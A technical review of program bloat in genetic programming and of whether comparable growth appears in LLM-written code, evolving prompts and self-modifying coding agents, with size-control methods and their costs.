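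Suppose the small tree crosses with an identical copy of itself, and every node is equally likely to be a cut point. The five branches that start inside 3x + 1 average 2.2 nodes, while branches across the whole tree average 3.4. Replacing one of those five is harmless and adds about 1.2 nodes on average. Cuts at the other six nodes remove 4.3 nodes on average, so those children shrink by about one node on average, and more often than not their output changes. The average change in size across all cuts is zero, as the equation requires, but selection then removes more of the children that shrank.

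If removal bias is a major cause, growth should slow when the inserted branch has to be about as large as the one it replaces. Langdon tested such an operator in *Size Fair and Homologous Tree Genetic Programming Crossovers* and found considerably less growth, with no loss of performance. This result supports removal bias, but crossover bias, discussed below, could also explain it, because the same restriction prevents crossover from producing large numbers of tiny programs.

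A related theory explains growth by the depth of changes, without relying on introns. As Kubalík describes it, changes deep in a tree tend to have smaller effects, and larger trees can be changed at deeper points. Larger parents therefore have more children that behave much as they do.

### Explanations that do not need introns

For any short program, many longer programs produce the same behaviour. If the functions are + and × and the leaves are x, 0 and 1, one program with a single node returns x. Four programs with three nodes also return x, such as x + 0 and 1·x, and so do 34 programs with five nodes. The share of programs that return x falls from 33% at one node to 16% at five, but the total number of programs rises much faster than that share falls.

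In *Fitness Causes Bloat*, Langdon and Poli (1997) built a theory on this imbalance. They evolved programs that guide an artificial ant along a trail of food, compared runs with and without selection for fitness, and found that selection caused the tendency to grow. They argue that after a while a search with a fixed scoring function finds mostly programs that score the same as existing ones. More of these programs are long than short, so a search that samples them at random will find more long ones.

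The theory is very general because it requires only variable length and a fixed score. Its weak point is that it assumes random sampling, whereas crossover makes children from the programs already in the population and does not draw evenly from all programs with a given score. According to the size equation, if every program in the population has the same fitness, symmetric crossover produces no expected growth, however many longer equivalents exist. The greater number of longer equivalents can cause growth only if shorter children lose fitness more often than longer ones.

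*Bounding Bloat in Genetic Programming* (2018) provides some evidence that variable length and selection do not always cause runaway growth. It analyses a mutation-only search with one parent at a time on two simple artificial problems. It proves that, even without a preference for small trees, trees stay within a polylogarithmic factor of the necessary size while the search is solving the problem. Such factors grow very slowly as the problem gets larger. The proof does not cover populations with crossover. It also covers only the search for a solution, whereas much of the growth in long GP runs comes after one has been found.

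A more recent theory applies to linear GP, in which a program is a sequence of instructions. *Bridging Fitness With Search Spaces By Fitness Supremums* (2025) measures a program's distance from a solution by the number of edits between them. It derives that moving to a program one instruction longer is expected to reduce this distance more than moving to another program of the same length. This would favor growth even without introns. Yet on four regression problems, the average error of randomly sampled programs increased with their size, so the proposed advantage comes from the move to a longer program rather than from length itself.

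**Crossover bias.** Stephen Dignum and Riccardo Poli proposed this explanation in 2007. Crossover leaves average size unchanged but greatly alters the spread of sizes. Poli, Langdon and Dignum (2006), in *On the Limiting Distribution of Program Sizes in Tree-based Genetic Programming*, had already worked out where repeated crossover leads if selection does not interfere. For trees whose functions all take two inputs, the chance that a tree has n functions approaches

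Pr(n) = (1 − 2p) × C(2n + 1, n) × (1 − p)ⁿ⁺¹ × pⁿ

where C(2n + 1, n) is the number of ways to choose n items from 2n + 1, and p is a constant that sets the average size. A tree with n functions has 2n + 1 nodes. When p is 1/3, the average tree has 11 nodes, but 22% of trees are single leaves and another 15% have only three nodes.

Few interesting problems have solutions that small. Selection discards the tiny programs, which raises the average size, and crossover then produces more tiny ones. This explanation predicts growth wherever useful programs have a minimum size. It also predicts faster growth if crossover has time to spread out program sizes before selection starts, and Banzhaf and Bakurov report that Dignum and Poli demonstrated this.

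Crossover bias follows closely from the size equation and doesn't depend on introns. But it applies only to operators that swap branches in this way, so it cannot explain why Banzhaf and Bakurov saw the most growth in runs with 80% mutation.

### Runs of up to 100,000 generations

In *Long-Term Evolution of Genetic Programming Populations*, Langdon (2017) let runs continue far beyond the usual few dozen generations to find out whether bloat ever ends. The task was the six-input multiplexer, a Boolean problem in which two inputs select which of the other four to output. The 64 fitness cases covered every possible input, so a program with a perfect score had solved the problem. The main runs used 500 programs, tournaments of seven, and crossover without mutation, and stopped when a program's tree reached a million nodes.

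The trees kept growing after the first perfect solution appeared, and even after the whole population reached a perfect score, which happened by generation 312 in a typical run. Crossover still occasionally damaged a child, so most later generations had at least one program that scored below the maximum. A single such program takes part in only about 14 of the 1,000 tournaments that choose the next parents. Over thousands of generations, this very weak selection was enough to produce enormous trees.

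Langdon's records of the damaged children help separate the explanations. In one typical run, 6,695 children scored worse than their two perfect parents. About 51% were smaller than the parent that supplied their root, 30% were larger and 19% were the same size. Harmful crossovers therefore tended to remove code, as removal bias predicts. But 90% of those parents were already smaller than average, by much more than crossover changed the size of their children. In this converged population, the damaged children were small mainly because small parents produced more of them, which supports the explanation that programs grow as a defence against crossover.

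Introns, which Langdon defines narrowly as code that cannot affect the output even if crossover alters it, provided only part of the protection. Each function in these trees tends to lose information about its inputs. After enough layers, a branch can return the same value in all 64 cases although nothing in it is fixed at zero or one. Changes far below the top of such a branch rarely alter its value. Over 500 generations after the population had converged, 99.6% of crossovers changed only code beneath a constant branch. These roughly 498 crossovers per generation produced about 1.9 damaged children, while the other two or so produced 0.8. A crossover outside the protected code was therefore about a hundred times as likely to do damage.

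Spare copies of the solution could also have protected a program's descendants, but Langdon found almost exactly one complete solution per tree for several thousand generations.

If programs grow because larger ones are less likely to have children damaged by crossover, growth should stop once crossover rarely hits working code. Langdon estimated that this happens when trees exceed about 248,500 nodes. With 500 crossovers per generation and about 497 working nodes per tree, the expected number of hits per generation (500 × 497 divided by tree size) then falls below one. Beyond that size, all programs in many generations have the same fitness, so average size changes at random. If it falls far enough, small programs become vulnerable to damage again and selection resumes.

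Ten runs with a population of 50 and no imposed size limit tested the idea over up to 100,000 generations. The predicted limit was about 25,000 nodes, and the median of the average tree size was 42,507, which is fairly close for such a rough estimate. But the largest trees in the ten runs had between 3.6 million and 115 million nodes, so the limit does not prevent huge temporary growth. By the end of each run, average size had fallen to between 0.01% and 6% of that run's largest tree.

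Other observations fit the theories less well. In the main runs, some declines in size lasted too long for a simple random walk, and Langdon found no evidence of a cause. Tree sizes also differed significantly from the distribution that crossover alone should produce. The predicted peak and tails were about right, but too many trees had similar sizes, probably because even weak selection still had an effect.

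*Quadratic Bloat in Genetic Programming*, an earlier study by Langdon, tested a prediction that program size would eventually grow with the square of the number of generations. Up to generation 50, the measured exponent was between 1.2 and 1.5. By generation 600, growth had reached the quadratic rate on a problem with continuous values, but convergence limited growth on a discrete problem.

*Faster Genetic Programming GPquick via multicore and Advanced Vector Extensions* (Langdon and Banzhaf, 2019) extended the work on continuous problems by evolving approximations to the curve x⁶ − 2x⁴ + x². All ten runs with 4,000 programs ended because a tree reached the size limit of about 15 million nodes. The exponents ranged from 1.1 to 1.9.

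The programs were also still improving. In each run, the best error fell on between 389 and 3,583 occasions, usually by smaller and smaller amounts. Whether all this growth counts as bloat depends on how much improvement justifies a larger program. For most uses, reducing an error that is already below one part in a thousand would not justify millions of extra nodes.

Langdon and Banzhaf also ran populations of 48 programs for up to a million generations, and the largest trees approached 400 million nodes. In ten of the eleven runs, trees repeatedly grew past 64 million nodes and then collapsed in size. In the eleventh, over 90% of the trees ended up with five nodes. Crossover between tiny trees produces few large ones, so a population can get stuck at that size.

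Extreme growth occurs in linear programs as well as trees. *Long Term Evolution Experiments with Linear Genetic Programming* (2026) describes runs evolving programs to predict a chaotic time series, which reached 100,000 generations and produced programs of 4 million instructions.

### How small the working part is

In Langdon's multiplexer run, one tree at generation 400 had 15,495 nodes, of which 111 affected the output. By generation 4,000, the largest tree had 328,723 nodes. The working code of all the perfect programs in the population fit into a shared region of 721 nodes around the root, and almost all of these programs had 82 of those nodes in common. The core changed little over thousands of generations while the surrounding code grew and shrank.

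Banzhaf and Bakurov measured the working part on more practical problems, in runs of 100 programs over 100 generations with no depth limit. Their method records the output of every branch on the training data. When two branches give the same outputs, it replaces the larger with the smaller. The simplified trees averaged a third to half the size of the originals and gave the same predictions on the training data, apart from rare rounding errors.

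A looser version, which also merges branches with similar outputs, made trees 10 to 20 times smaller, but some of the code it removed was useful. In the best programs, the rougher simplifications removed almost all the progress that evolution had made, and in one example they reduced the program to a single node. Even with the exact method, two branches that agree on the training data can differ on new inputs.

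After the early generations, the exactly simplified programs also grew, though much more slowly than the full trees. Some of the growth was therefore code that affected the output, which a theory based only on introns cannot explain. The share of code that affected the output was also far higher than in Langdon's trees. These runs were much shorter and used a different kind of problem, so there is no typical percentage of surplus code for GP as a whole.

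### Conditions to check in another search system

All of these explanations require that candidates can vary in size and that selection lacks effective parsimony pressure (a preference for smaller candidates), but their other conditions differ. The last row covers the second term in Price's theorem.

| Explanation | What must be true of the search | How to check it |
|---|---|---|
| Hitchhiking | Edits copy surplus code together with useful code, and nothing removes it later | Trace surplus passages back and see whether they entered or spread with changes that raised the score |
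| Defence against damaging edits | Edits often break working code, and larger candidates have a greater share of code where edits are harmless | Compare how often large and small parents with equal scores have worse children |
| Removal bias | Harmless edits remove less code than they add, while harmful edits tend to remove more | Measure the code added and removed by each edit, separately for children that keep their parent's score and children that lose fitness |
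| More long programs | The scoring is fixed, many candidates have equal scores, and shorter children lose fitness more often than longer ones | See whether growth continues after the best score levels off, and whether it slows when the fitness cases change during the run |
| Crossover bias | Edits leave average size unchanged but produce many candidates too small to work | Run the edits without selection, plot the sizes, and score the smallest candidates |
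| Edits that add code | The average edit adds more than it removes, whatever the effect on the score | Run the edits without selection and see whether average size rises |

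## Whether prompts and agent code grow in the same way

In an LLM system, growth from edits is easier to measure than growth from selection, because an agent can keep editing its own code without any selection.

### Agents that extend their own code

In *SlopCodeBench*, Orlanski, Roy and colleagues (2026) gave 15 coding agents 36 programming problems, divided into 196 checkpoints. At a problem's first checkpoint, the agent writes a program from scratch. At each later one, it receives an extended specification and its own earlier code, but not the earlier conversation, and it never sees the tests. In one problem, the agent first writes a tool that searches Python files for text. Later checkpoints add more programming languages, searches based on the structure of the code, and automatic fixes. An agent that scatters Python-specific logic through its first version has to work around it at later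 checkpoints.

The benchmark has no population and no selection between candidates. The agent's output at each checkpoint becomes the starting point for the next, whether or not it passed the tests. Any trend therefore comes from how the model edits code and from the growing specification.

Because every checkpoint asks for new features, the programs have to get longer, and length alone would reveal little. Orlanski and colleagues use two ratios instead. Verbosity is the share of lines that either duplicate the structure of other code or match one of 137 patterns of wasteful code, such as a variable used only once. Structural erosion measures how much of a program's complexity sits in functions that are already complex:

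mass(f) = CC(f) × √SLOC(f)

erosion = mass of functions with CC above 10 / mass of all functions

CC is a function's cyclomatic complexity, which is its number of branches plus one, and SLOC is its number of lines of code. Suppose a program has one function with a complexity of 20 and 100 lines, and ten functions with a complexity of 4 and 25 lines each. The large function has a mass of 200 and the small ones have a combined mass of 200, so erosion is 0.5. If the agent adds a feature to the large function, bringing it to a complexity of 30 and 144 lines, erosion rises to 0.64.

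Verbosity rose in 75.5% of trajectories and erosion in 77%. The average number of functions with a complexity of at least 10 rose from 3.6 to 23.7. In one problem, Claude Opus 4.7's main function grew from 38 lines to 240 over eight checkpoints. It started with Python's standard parser for command-line options and ended with a handwritten loop that had two near-identical branches for each of seven options.

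Almost all of the increase in verbosity came from duplication, which grew by 96%, while the density of wasteful patterns grew by only 0.3%. As the agents went on, they repeated more structures that a shared function could have handled, but their individual lines did not get worse.

For comparison, Orlanski and colleagues measured 473 open-source Python repositories at up to 30 points in each one's history. The latest versions averaged 0.19 for verbosity and 0.34 for erosion, against 0.44 and 0.68 for the agents. The two groups differ less in the direction of change. Among repositories with at least five sampled commits, 68% also ended up more verbose than they began, not far below the agents' 75.5%. Erosion rose in only 53% of repositories, so it separates the two groups better.

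The agents' code also got worse faster. Its verbosity rose by 0.0144 per checkpoint, while the median repository's rose by 0.0022 per sampled commit. The difference is large enough to take seriously, but the exact ratio means little because the steps are not equivalent. A checkpoint adds a substantial feature to a small, new program, while the work between two sampled commits in an established project could be much more or much less.

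Little of this is bloat in the strict sense. If an agent copies a block of code and changes one detail, both copies may be needed, so neither is an intron. Erosion had almost no correlation (−0.018) with whether the agent passed the next checkpoint. The number of lines had a somewhat stronger correlation with passing (−0.212), and a correlation of 0.502 with the next checkpoint's cost. But later checkpoints tend to have both longer programs and more requirements, so these figures do not show that length caused the failures.

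A controlled experiment gives better evidence that agent-written code is harder to build on. In *Do AI Agents Write Less Maintainable Code Than Human Developers?*, agents attempted the same follow-up task on either human-written or agent-written code. Across four models, the success rate was 1 to 13 percentage points lower on agent-written code. This matters for self-modifying agents because each new version has to build on what an earlier one wrote.

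### Quality instructions and newer models

Orlanski and colleagues also tried a prompt that told agents to avoid oversized functions, unnecessary checks, heavy nesting and similar faults. It cut GPT 5.5's average erosion from 0.49 to 0.21 and its verbosity from 0.32 to 0.21. The code usually started cleaner but deteriorated at about the same rate as without the prompt. GPT 5.4 was the only model whose code improved between the first checkpoint and the last.

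Later models have not clearly solved the problem. Snorkel AI, which helped fund the benchmark, lists an erosion of 0.700 for Claude Opus 5.5 on its *Software Engineering* leaderboard, and 0.559 and 0.701 for two GPT-6 Astra runs at different effort settings. The models in the paper ranged from 0.49 to 0.76. Astra's verbosity looks much better, as low as 0.158, but the leaderboard seems to calculate verbosity differently, so the figures may not be comparable. All these figures are averages over checkpoints, so they don't show whether newer models' code deteriorates more slowly.

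*Metrics-in-the-Loop* (Chapados, Gagné and Dziri, 2026) tested four newer models on 35 of the problems. After each turn that changed code, the agent received a general reminder to keep its functions readable and simple. In another condition, it also received a list of the functions it had just changed whose complexity exceeded 6. With the reminder alone, final erosion was between 0.43 and 0.70 for three of the models and 0.046 for Claude Haiku 5.5. With the list, erosion stayed at or below 0.022 at every checkpoint for all four.

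Much of that improvement came from splitting large functions into smaller ones. Chapados and colleagues recalculated erosion as if every function called from only one place were still part of its caller. For the three models with high erosion, only 8% to 18% of the improvement remained. But these models' programs had 14% to 21% fewer branches, so some of the simplification was real. Erosion therefore rises steadily in LLM-written code by default, but the right feedback can change that.

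### A reluctance to delete

Growth is easier to explain if models tend to leave old code in place. *To Add Is Machine, To Delete Is Human* (2026) measured this in repairs to real projects. The models edited the correct file for over 92% of the lines that a repair needed to remove, but deleted only 45% to 52% of those lines.

In *RepoClean*, Yuan, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested deletion more directly. They restored code that developers had removed from 34 Python projects, choosing cases where restoring it made tests fail. The current features were all still there, so an agent only had to find and delete the obsolete code. The best of seven models, GPT-6 Astra, fully solved 23% of the 200 tasks.

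In a further experiment on 40 of the tasks, Yuan and colleagues replaced the request to clean up with a general request to repair the project. The share of obsolete lines deleted fell from about 70% to 37% for GPT-6.1 Sol, from 70% to 33% for DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, and from 50% to 22% for Qwen3.8-27B. But the models' average scores for getting failing tests to pass changed by less than seven points. Tests alone would therefore have shown little difference between repairs that left very different amounts of obsolete code.

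Deleting code can also do damage. In 113 of the tasks, some tests were passing at the start. Across the seven models, about 15% of runs on those tasks broke at least one test file that had worked. Yuan and colleagues did not measure how often comparable additions break something, so this result does not show that deletion is riskier than addition.

Training may be part of the cause. The review *Beyond Passing Tests* (2026) cites one study in which reward models favoured longer responses and another in which a common reinforcement-learning method artificially lengthened them, but neither looked at code quality. *To Add Is Machine, To Delete Is Human* gives more direct evidence that training can change the habit: adding 12,800 deletion examples to a small model's training reduced its failures to delete by 13.9 percentage points. It also raised the model's score on SWE-bench Verified by 5.3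 points, so keeping old code was not just useful caution.

### Program size in searches with selection

Pelleriti and colleagues recorded searches that used both selection and an LLM editor, so both sources of growth could operate. In the median run on a mathematical task, the best program was 1.33 times as long as the starting program and had 1.70 times as many numerical constants. On contest problems, which began with much longer programs, both ratios stayed at about 1.0.

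This growth is slow, at roughly 5% per edit, since the ratio was 1.33 and the best program on a mathematical task was typically six edits from the start. In GP, Langdon's multiplexer trees reached hundreds of thousands of nodes, but those runs lasted thousands of generations, while the LLM searches stopped after 100 iterations.

The measurement also misses any growth in candidates' length after the best score levels off, which is when GP bloat is most obvious. It follows the best program found so far, which changes only when the score improves, so every increase in length it recorded came with some gain. The average length of all candidates during plateaus would be a better test. Many runs had long plateaus, and the best score on contest problems typically arrived about halfway through.

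van Stein, Kononova and colleagues (2025), in *Code Evolution Graphs*, followed the size of every candidate in searches that used LLMs to write optimization algorithms. They counted the lexical tokens in each program, meaning its names, numbers and symbols. The count tended to rise as the search went on, most clearly when GPT-4o edited one parent at a time.

The value of the extra complexity depended on the task. More complex programs tended to score better at general numerical optimization and at packing items into bins as they arrive, so growth may have been useful there. Simpler programs tended to do better on the travelling salesperson problem (finding the shortest route through a set of cities), but complexity still increased over the search.

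That last case is the closest match to GP bloat in these studies, but it is weak evidence. In one of the two systems tested on the travelling salesperson problem, no measure of the code correlated strongly with the score. The experiments also used no model later than GPT-4o. Repeating them with current models would cost little and would give much better evidence on whether unhelpful growth persists.

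### Prompts and agent scaffolds

Prompts can grow quickly too. GEPA turned a one-line instruction into a long brief, but the longer prompt scored better, so this growth was not bloat. Agrawal and colleagues report that GEPA's prompts were up to about nine times shorter than those from MIPROv2, an optimizer that also inserts worked examples. Because that comparison covers only the final prompts, it does not show whether GEPA's prompts kept growing after they had stopped improving.

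Repeated rewriting can also make a text much too short. *Agentic Context Engineering* (2025) describes an agent that kept notes on what it had learned and had an LLM rewrite all of them at each step. In one step, the notes shrank from about 18,000 tokens to about 120, and accuracy fell below that of an agent with no notes. The paper's own method adds and updates separate entries instead. This prevents a sudden collapse, but the notes will keep growing unless another step removes redundant entries.

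How an LLM edits a prompt or program affects how much it grows. When an LLM rewrites a whole prompt, it has to reproduce everything worth keeping and may lose some of it by accident. When it edits selected passages, as in AlphaEvolve, everything else stays, including code that no longer has a purpose.

The Darwin Gödel Machine also favors growth because every edit starts from a feature request. This is a reasonable way to improve an agent that started with two basic tools, but the loop has no regular step for removing features.

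It is also unclear how many of its features the final agent needed, because the two reduced versions of the DGM removed parts of the search, not features of the finished agent. Deleting each added feature in turn and rerunning the benchmark would show which ones contributed to the higher score, but that many runs would be expensive.

### Which explanations of bloat apply

**Crossover bias** does not apply, because LLM systems that combine candidates don't exchange random branches. A collapsed set of notes is a little like the tiny programs that crossover produces, because selection would probably discard it too, but one recorded collapse doesn't show that collapses happen regularly.

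Edits that add code are the best-supported cause of growth. SlopCodeBench shows code getting worse without any selection, and the deletion experiments show models leaving obsolete code in place. The DGM's feature requests also encourage additions. But LLM edits don't always make programs grow much. The LLM's programs stayed small in the experiment by Gurkan and colleagues, where many prompts asked for small changes, and the contest programs in the EvoTrace runs barely grew. The request and the starting program seem to affect growth as much as the model does.

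**Removal bias**, in which harmless edits remove less code than harmful ones, has a plausible counterpart in LLM agents. An LLM that leaves old code alone avoids breaking anything that depends on it, and a test-based score rarely penalizes the leftover code. No one has yet measured how often additions and deletions in the same search lower the score, so the growth could come entirely from the models' habits rather than from selection.

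**Defence against damaging edits** looks much less likely. Useless code protects a GP program only because crossover picks where to cut at random, whereas an LLM chooses where to edit. Damaging edits are common in agents too, since almost half of those in the DGM's main run failed to compile or lost the ability to edit code. But adding 1,000 dead lines would not draw an LLM's edits away from the working code in the same way, and might make mistakes more likely by giving it more to read. Longer programs were less likely to pass the next SlopCodeBench checkpoint, which fits that possibility but also has other explanations.

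The short lineages in the EvoTrace runs also leave little time for such protection to evolve. It could evolve in much longer runs, but only if something made edits land in useless code.

There are more long programs than short ones, which could matter here because many searches spend a long time without improving their best score. Whether neutral changes can accumulate during that time depends on the rules for keeping candidates. In the runs that Pelleriti and colleagues collected, GEPA rejected 1,708 of 2,137 programs, while the records of the other three frameworks contain no rejections among 8,535 programs. The DGM also keeps every agent that still works.

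GEPA's rule should slow the spread of changes that make no difference, because a new version must beat its parent on a small sample of tasks. A useless addition can still pass if the new version scores higher on that sample by chance. Even where neutral changes survive easily, the LLM's own biases determine how often it proposes longer programs.

**Hitchhiking** transfers most easily, because one LLM edit can contain many separate changes. About two-thirds of the edits in the EvoTrace runs had more than one label. If an edit adds a better algorithm along with two unnecessary checks, selection can only keep or reject the whole edit. Edits that added a component beside existing code were 1.21 times as common in the ancestry of the final best programs as among edits in general. Hitchhiking would produce this pattern, but so would useful additions, and only removing the added parts one at a time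 could tell the two apart.

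## Ways to limit size and what they cost

GP researchers had working remedies for bloat long before they understood its causes. Most apply parsimony pressure during selection, which requires deciding how much fitness a shorter program is worth. If the pressure is too strong or is applied to the wrong programs, the search can fail altogether.

### The standard methods

The simplest method is a hard limit on the size or depth of a tree. A common rule of thumb is to guess the size of the smallest possible solution and add 50% to 200%. Koza's version discards any child that exceeds the limit and copies a parent in its place. Parents close to the limit have oversized children most often, so it copies them most often, and the population fills with programs that barely fit within the limit. It is better to give oversized children a fitness of zero or to repeat the crossover with new cut points.

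A linear penalty replaces each program's fitness f with f − c·s, where s is its size in nodes and c is a constant. With c at 0.1, ten extra nodes must raise f by more than one point to improve the program's score. Programs still bloat if c is too low, and the search produces tiny, useless programs if c is too high. The right value depends on the problem and can change during a run.

Lexicographic parsimony pressure, as Lissovoi and Oliveto define it, uses size only to break ties, so the smaller of two equally fit programs wins. It needs no constant, but it has little effect on problems where exact ties are rare. When the score is a continuous error, even a tiny improvement outweighs any reduction in size.

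The search can also treat size as a second objective alongside fitness. One program dominates another if it is at least as good on both size and fitness and better on one of them, and the search favours programs that no other program dominates. In the earlier size equation example, the four programs had sizes 3, 5, 7 and 9 and fitnesses 2, 3, 3 and 4. The five-node program dominates the seven-node one, so the search favours the programs with 3, 5 and 9 nodes. The drawback is that the smallest program can survive however badly it scores, because no larger program can dominate it.

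The Tarpeian method gives the worst possible fitness to a random share of the programs that are longer than average, without running them, which saves computing time. But Dabhi and Chaudhary warn that it becomes too aggressive when the share is large, because it rejects long programs without checking how good they are.

Automatic simplification changes the programs themselves, for example by replacing x − x with 0. Dabhi and Chaudhary report that doing this during a run can cause premature convergence. Simplifying only the final program avoids that risk, but the search still spends time running the surplus code.

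### A penalty that cancels expected growth

Poli and McPhee derived a way to calculate the penalty constant from the population itself. When selection is proportional to fitness, expected growth is Cov(s, f) / mean(f). With a linear penalty, selection acts on f − c·s instead, so expected growth becomes

Cov(s, f − c·s) / mean(f − c·s) = [Cov(s, f) − c·Var(s)] / [mean(f) − c·mean(s)]

Var(s) appears because the covariance of size with itself is its variance. Growth is zero when the top of the fraction is zero, which gives

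c = Cov(s, f) / Var(s)

This is also the slope of the best-fitting straight line through a plot of fitness against size. The penalty therefore removes the part of fitness that this line predicts from size.

In the four-program example, the covariance is 1.5. The sizes differ from their mean of 6 by 3, 1, 1 and 3, so the variance is (9 + 1 + 1 + 9)/4 = 5, and c is 1.5/5 = 0.3.

| Size | Fitness | Fitness after penalty | Chance of selection before | Chance after |
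|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 1.1 | 17% | 23% |
| 5 | 3 | 1.5 | 25% | 31% |
| 7 | 3 | 0.9 | 25% | 19% |
| 9 | 4 | 1.3 | 33% | 27% |

The expected size of a parent is now (3×1.1 + 5×1.5 + 7×0.9 + 9×1.3)/4.8 = 6, the same as the current mean, so expected growth has fallen from 0.5 nodes per generation to zero.

The system has to recalculate c every generation because the covariance and variance keep changing. The formula is exact only when selection is proportional to fitness, and it is an approximation for tournament selection.

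The table also shows a cost. The program with the highest fitness is no longer the most likely parent, and the formula takes no account of whether its extra nodes do useful work. If the solution needs 15 nodes, holding the average at 6 will make it harder to find. Poli and McPhee therefore let the user choose a target size that changes over time, so that programs can grow in some phases and have to shrink in others. For a target growth of d nodes per generation, the same algebra gives

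c = [Cov(s, f) − d·mean(f)] / [Var(s) − d·mean(s)]

Setting d to 0.5 in the example makes c zero because selection already produces that much growth without a penalty. The method controls average size tightly, but the user still has to know what size would be useful.

### When preferring short programs blocks the search

Breaking fitness ties in favor of the smaller program never sacrifices fitness, but it can make a solvable problem impossible to solve. Kötzing, Lagodzinski and colleagues proved this in *Destructiveness of Lexicographic Parsimony Pressure and Alleviation by a Concatenation Crossover* (2018).

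The +c-Majority problem has n variables, each with a positive and a negative symbol. A program is a tree with these symbols as its leaves, and its score is the number of variables that have at least c more positive leaves than negative ones. The search keeps a single tree and inserts, deletes or substitutes one random leaf at a time. It accepts the new tree if the score rises, or if the score stays the same and the tree is no larger.

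Suppose c is 2 and the tree has no leaves for some variable. The tree needs two positive leaves for that variable to earn the point. Adding one makes the tree larger without changing the score, so the search rejects it and never gets to add the second. A substitution can bring in a new leaf without changing the size, but only by replacing a leaf that can be removed without lowering the score, and there are too few of those. Kötzing and colleagues prove that if c is greater than 1 and the starting tree has fewer than n leaves, the search never reaches the best score. In their experiments, the same search without the size preference solved the problem efficiently, because it could accumulate leaves that didn't immediately raise the score.

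They also give a problem with the opposite result. In 2/3-SuperMajority, a variable counts only if at least two-thirds of its leaves are positive, and larger majorities earn a bonus. The bonus keeps rewarding extra leaves, so the tree keeps growing without size control. Variables below the two-thirds threshold gain both positive and negative leaves, which makes them less and less likely to reach it. With high probability, a fixed fraction of them never do. The search succeeds when ties are broken in favor of smaller trees.

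Kötzing and colleagues could solve both problems by adding a simple crossover, which joins two whole trees under a new root and then trims the result with the search that prefers smaller trees. If one parent has both leaves that the other lacks, the child gets both at once.

These problems are artificial, and real programs depend on the order of their parts. But the obstacle is general, because any component that is useless without a second one looks like surplus code until the second is added. An LLM is less exposed to this problem than a search that mutates one leaf at a time, because it can add both components in a single edit. The risk is greater when a change is too large for one edit. The drops in score along the best DGM agent's lineage suggest that a useful step doesn't always raise the score immediately.

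### Bloat control does not ensure generalization

One reason to limit size is the hope that shorter programs will do better on new cases. Operator equalisation is a good test of this because it controls size very closely. The user specifies the distribution of program lengths in the population, and the system accepts or rejects each new program with a probability that depends on its length.

Silva and Vanneschi (2009), in *Using operator equalisation for prediction of drug toxicity with genetic programming*, tried two variants of the method. Both eliminated bloat, but overfitting remained a problem. They concluded that bloat and overfitting are independent. Silva and Vanneschi (2012), in *Bloat free genetic programming*, applied the method to predicting how much of an oral drug dose reaches the bloodstream, and again reported unexpected behaviour related to overfitting.

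The toxicity result shows that programs can overfit without bloat, but not that overfitting and bloat are "independent". Bloat could still make overfitting worse on some problems.

The result is less surprising because a node count doesn't measure how erratic a program's output is. The program sin(1000·x) has four nodes, but its output oscillates many times between neighbouring test cases. A sum of fifty copies of x has 99 nodes and is a straight line. Dabhi and Chaudhary distinguish this behavioural complexity from the structural complexity of the tree. One measure of it is the lowest degree of polynomial that approximates the program's output. A penalty on such a measure targets erratic behaviour more directly than a penalty on size.

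### Prompt length and the scope of rules

A short prompt can overfit too, if its few rules apply only to the examples the optimizer saw. Fu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *TextReg*, therefore define a prompt's inefficiency using both length and scope:

inefficiency = number of tokens × (1 − average scope)

A rule's scope is its average relevance to the task's inputs, on a scale from 0 to 1. For a counting task, "list each item before giving the total" has a broad scope, while a rule that tomatoes count as vegetables has a narrow one. A 200-token prompt with an average scope of 0.9 has an inefficiency of 20. If the prompt grows to 400 tokens and its average scope falls to 0.5, its inefficiency rises to 200.

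This formula would be a poor target for direct optimization. A prompt whose rules all applied everywhere would have zero inefficiency at any length, and an unnecessary but universal rule could improve a prompt's figure by raising the average. TextReg never calculates the number, because no one can measure scope directly. It uses LLM judgments and a token count in three stages:

1. **Filter the feedback.** An LLM examines errors on a small batch of examples and suggests corrections. TextReg keeps those that state a general rule and discards those that only patch one case or change the style. It also records how often each rule has come up before, and treats recurrence as evidence that the rule is general.
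2. **Check the last edit.** If the prompt grew by more than 20%, TextReg writes an instruction to compress it. If an LLM judges that the rules became narrower, TextReg writes an instruction to generalize them.
3. **Rewrite the prompt.** The filtered feedback determines what has to change, and the instructions from the second stage affect only how the new prompt expresses it. A useful correction can still make the prompt longer.

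Fu and colleagues optimized prompts on logic puzzles with three objects and tested them on puzzles with five and seven. The main baseline was TextGrad, which also uses an LLM's written criticism to rewrite prompts but doesn't control their length or scope. The table gives percentage accuracy, averaged over four small open models. The fixed prompt is just an instruction to reason step by step. TextGrad with extra calls chose among eight rewrites at each step, so it made slightly more optimizer calls than TextReg.

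| Test puzzles | Fixed prompt | TextGrad | TextGrad, extra calls | TextGrad, length penalty | TextReg |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logical deduction, 5 objects | 55.2 | 49.8 | 54.9 | 54.8 | 56.9 |
| Logical deduction, 7 objects | 49.3 | 46.1 | 50.1 | 48.5 | 51.5 |
| Tracking swapped objects, 5 | 56.5 | 59.4 | 63.0 | 60.2 | 68.4 |
| Tracking swapped objects, 7 | 52.0 | 57.7 | 63.6 | 58.6 | 64.1 |

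TextReg came first in every row, though sometimes narrowly. On logical deduction, it led TextGrad mostly because TextGrad's prompts did worse than the fixed one. On the hardest tracking puzzles, extra calls alone did almost as well as TextReg. When Fu and colleagues tested the same prompts on a larger model, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, TextReg's lead over TextGrad shrank from 5–9 points to 1–2. Current models are much stronger still, so they may benefit less.

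The evidence against targeting length alone is more convincing. The length penalty improved TextGrad's results on all four tests, but TextReg still did better on every one. REVOLVE, an optimizer that tracks how a model's responses change between steps, ended with shorter prompts than TextReg (131 tokens against 160) but lower accuracy on the seven-object puzzles (43.9% against 47.0%, with two of the models). TextGrad's prompts grew from 41 tokens to 351 over the same 12 steps, and its accuracy fell from 42.0% to 39.8%.

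Removing any one of the three stages reduced accuracy on the harder puzzles for all four models. On new three-object puzzles, full TextReg was about two points less accurate than TextGrad. Removing the check on edits raised accuracy on these puzzles from 88.8% to 90.1%, so some of the detail the check suppresses helps on familiar puzzles. Removing the feedback filter lowered accuracy on both familiar and harder puzzles, which suggests that much of the narrow feedback helped with neither.

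### Compression after progress stops

A search can also let a prompt grow while growth helps and shorten it only when progress stops. *No Loss, No Gain* (Shi, Chen and colleagues, 2025) uses this approach in an optimizer called GRACE. At each step, an LLM examines three failures and three successes, then revises the prompt to correct errors without discarding what already works. GRACE keeps the revision only if it raises the validation score. After five rejections in a row, GRACE has the LLM merge redundant instructions and replace specific ones with general guidance, then continues from the compressed prompt.

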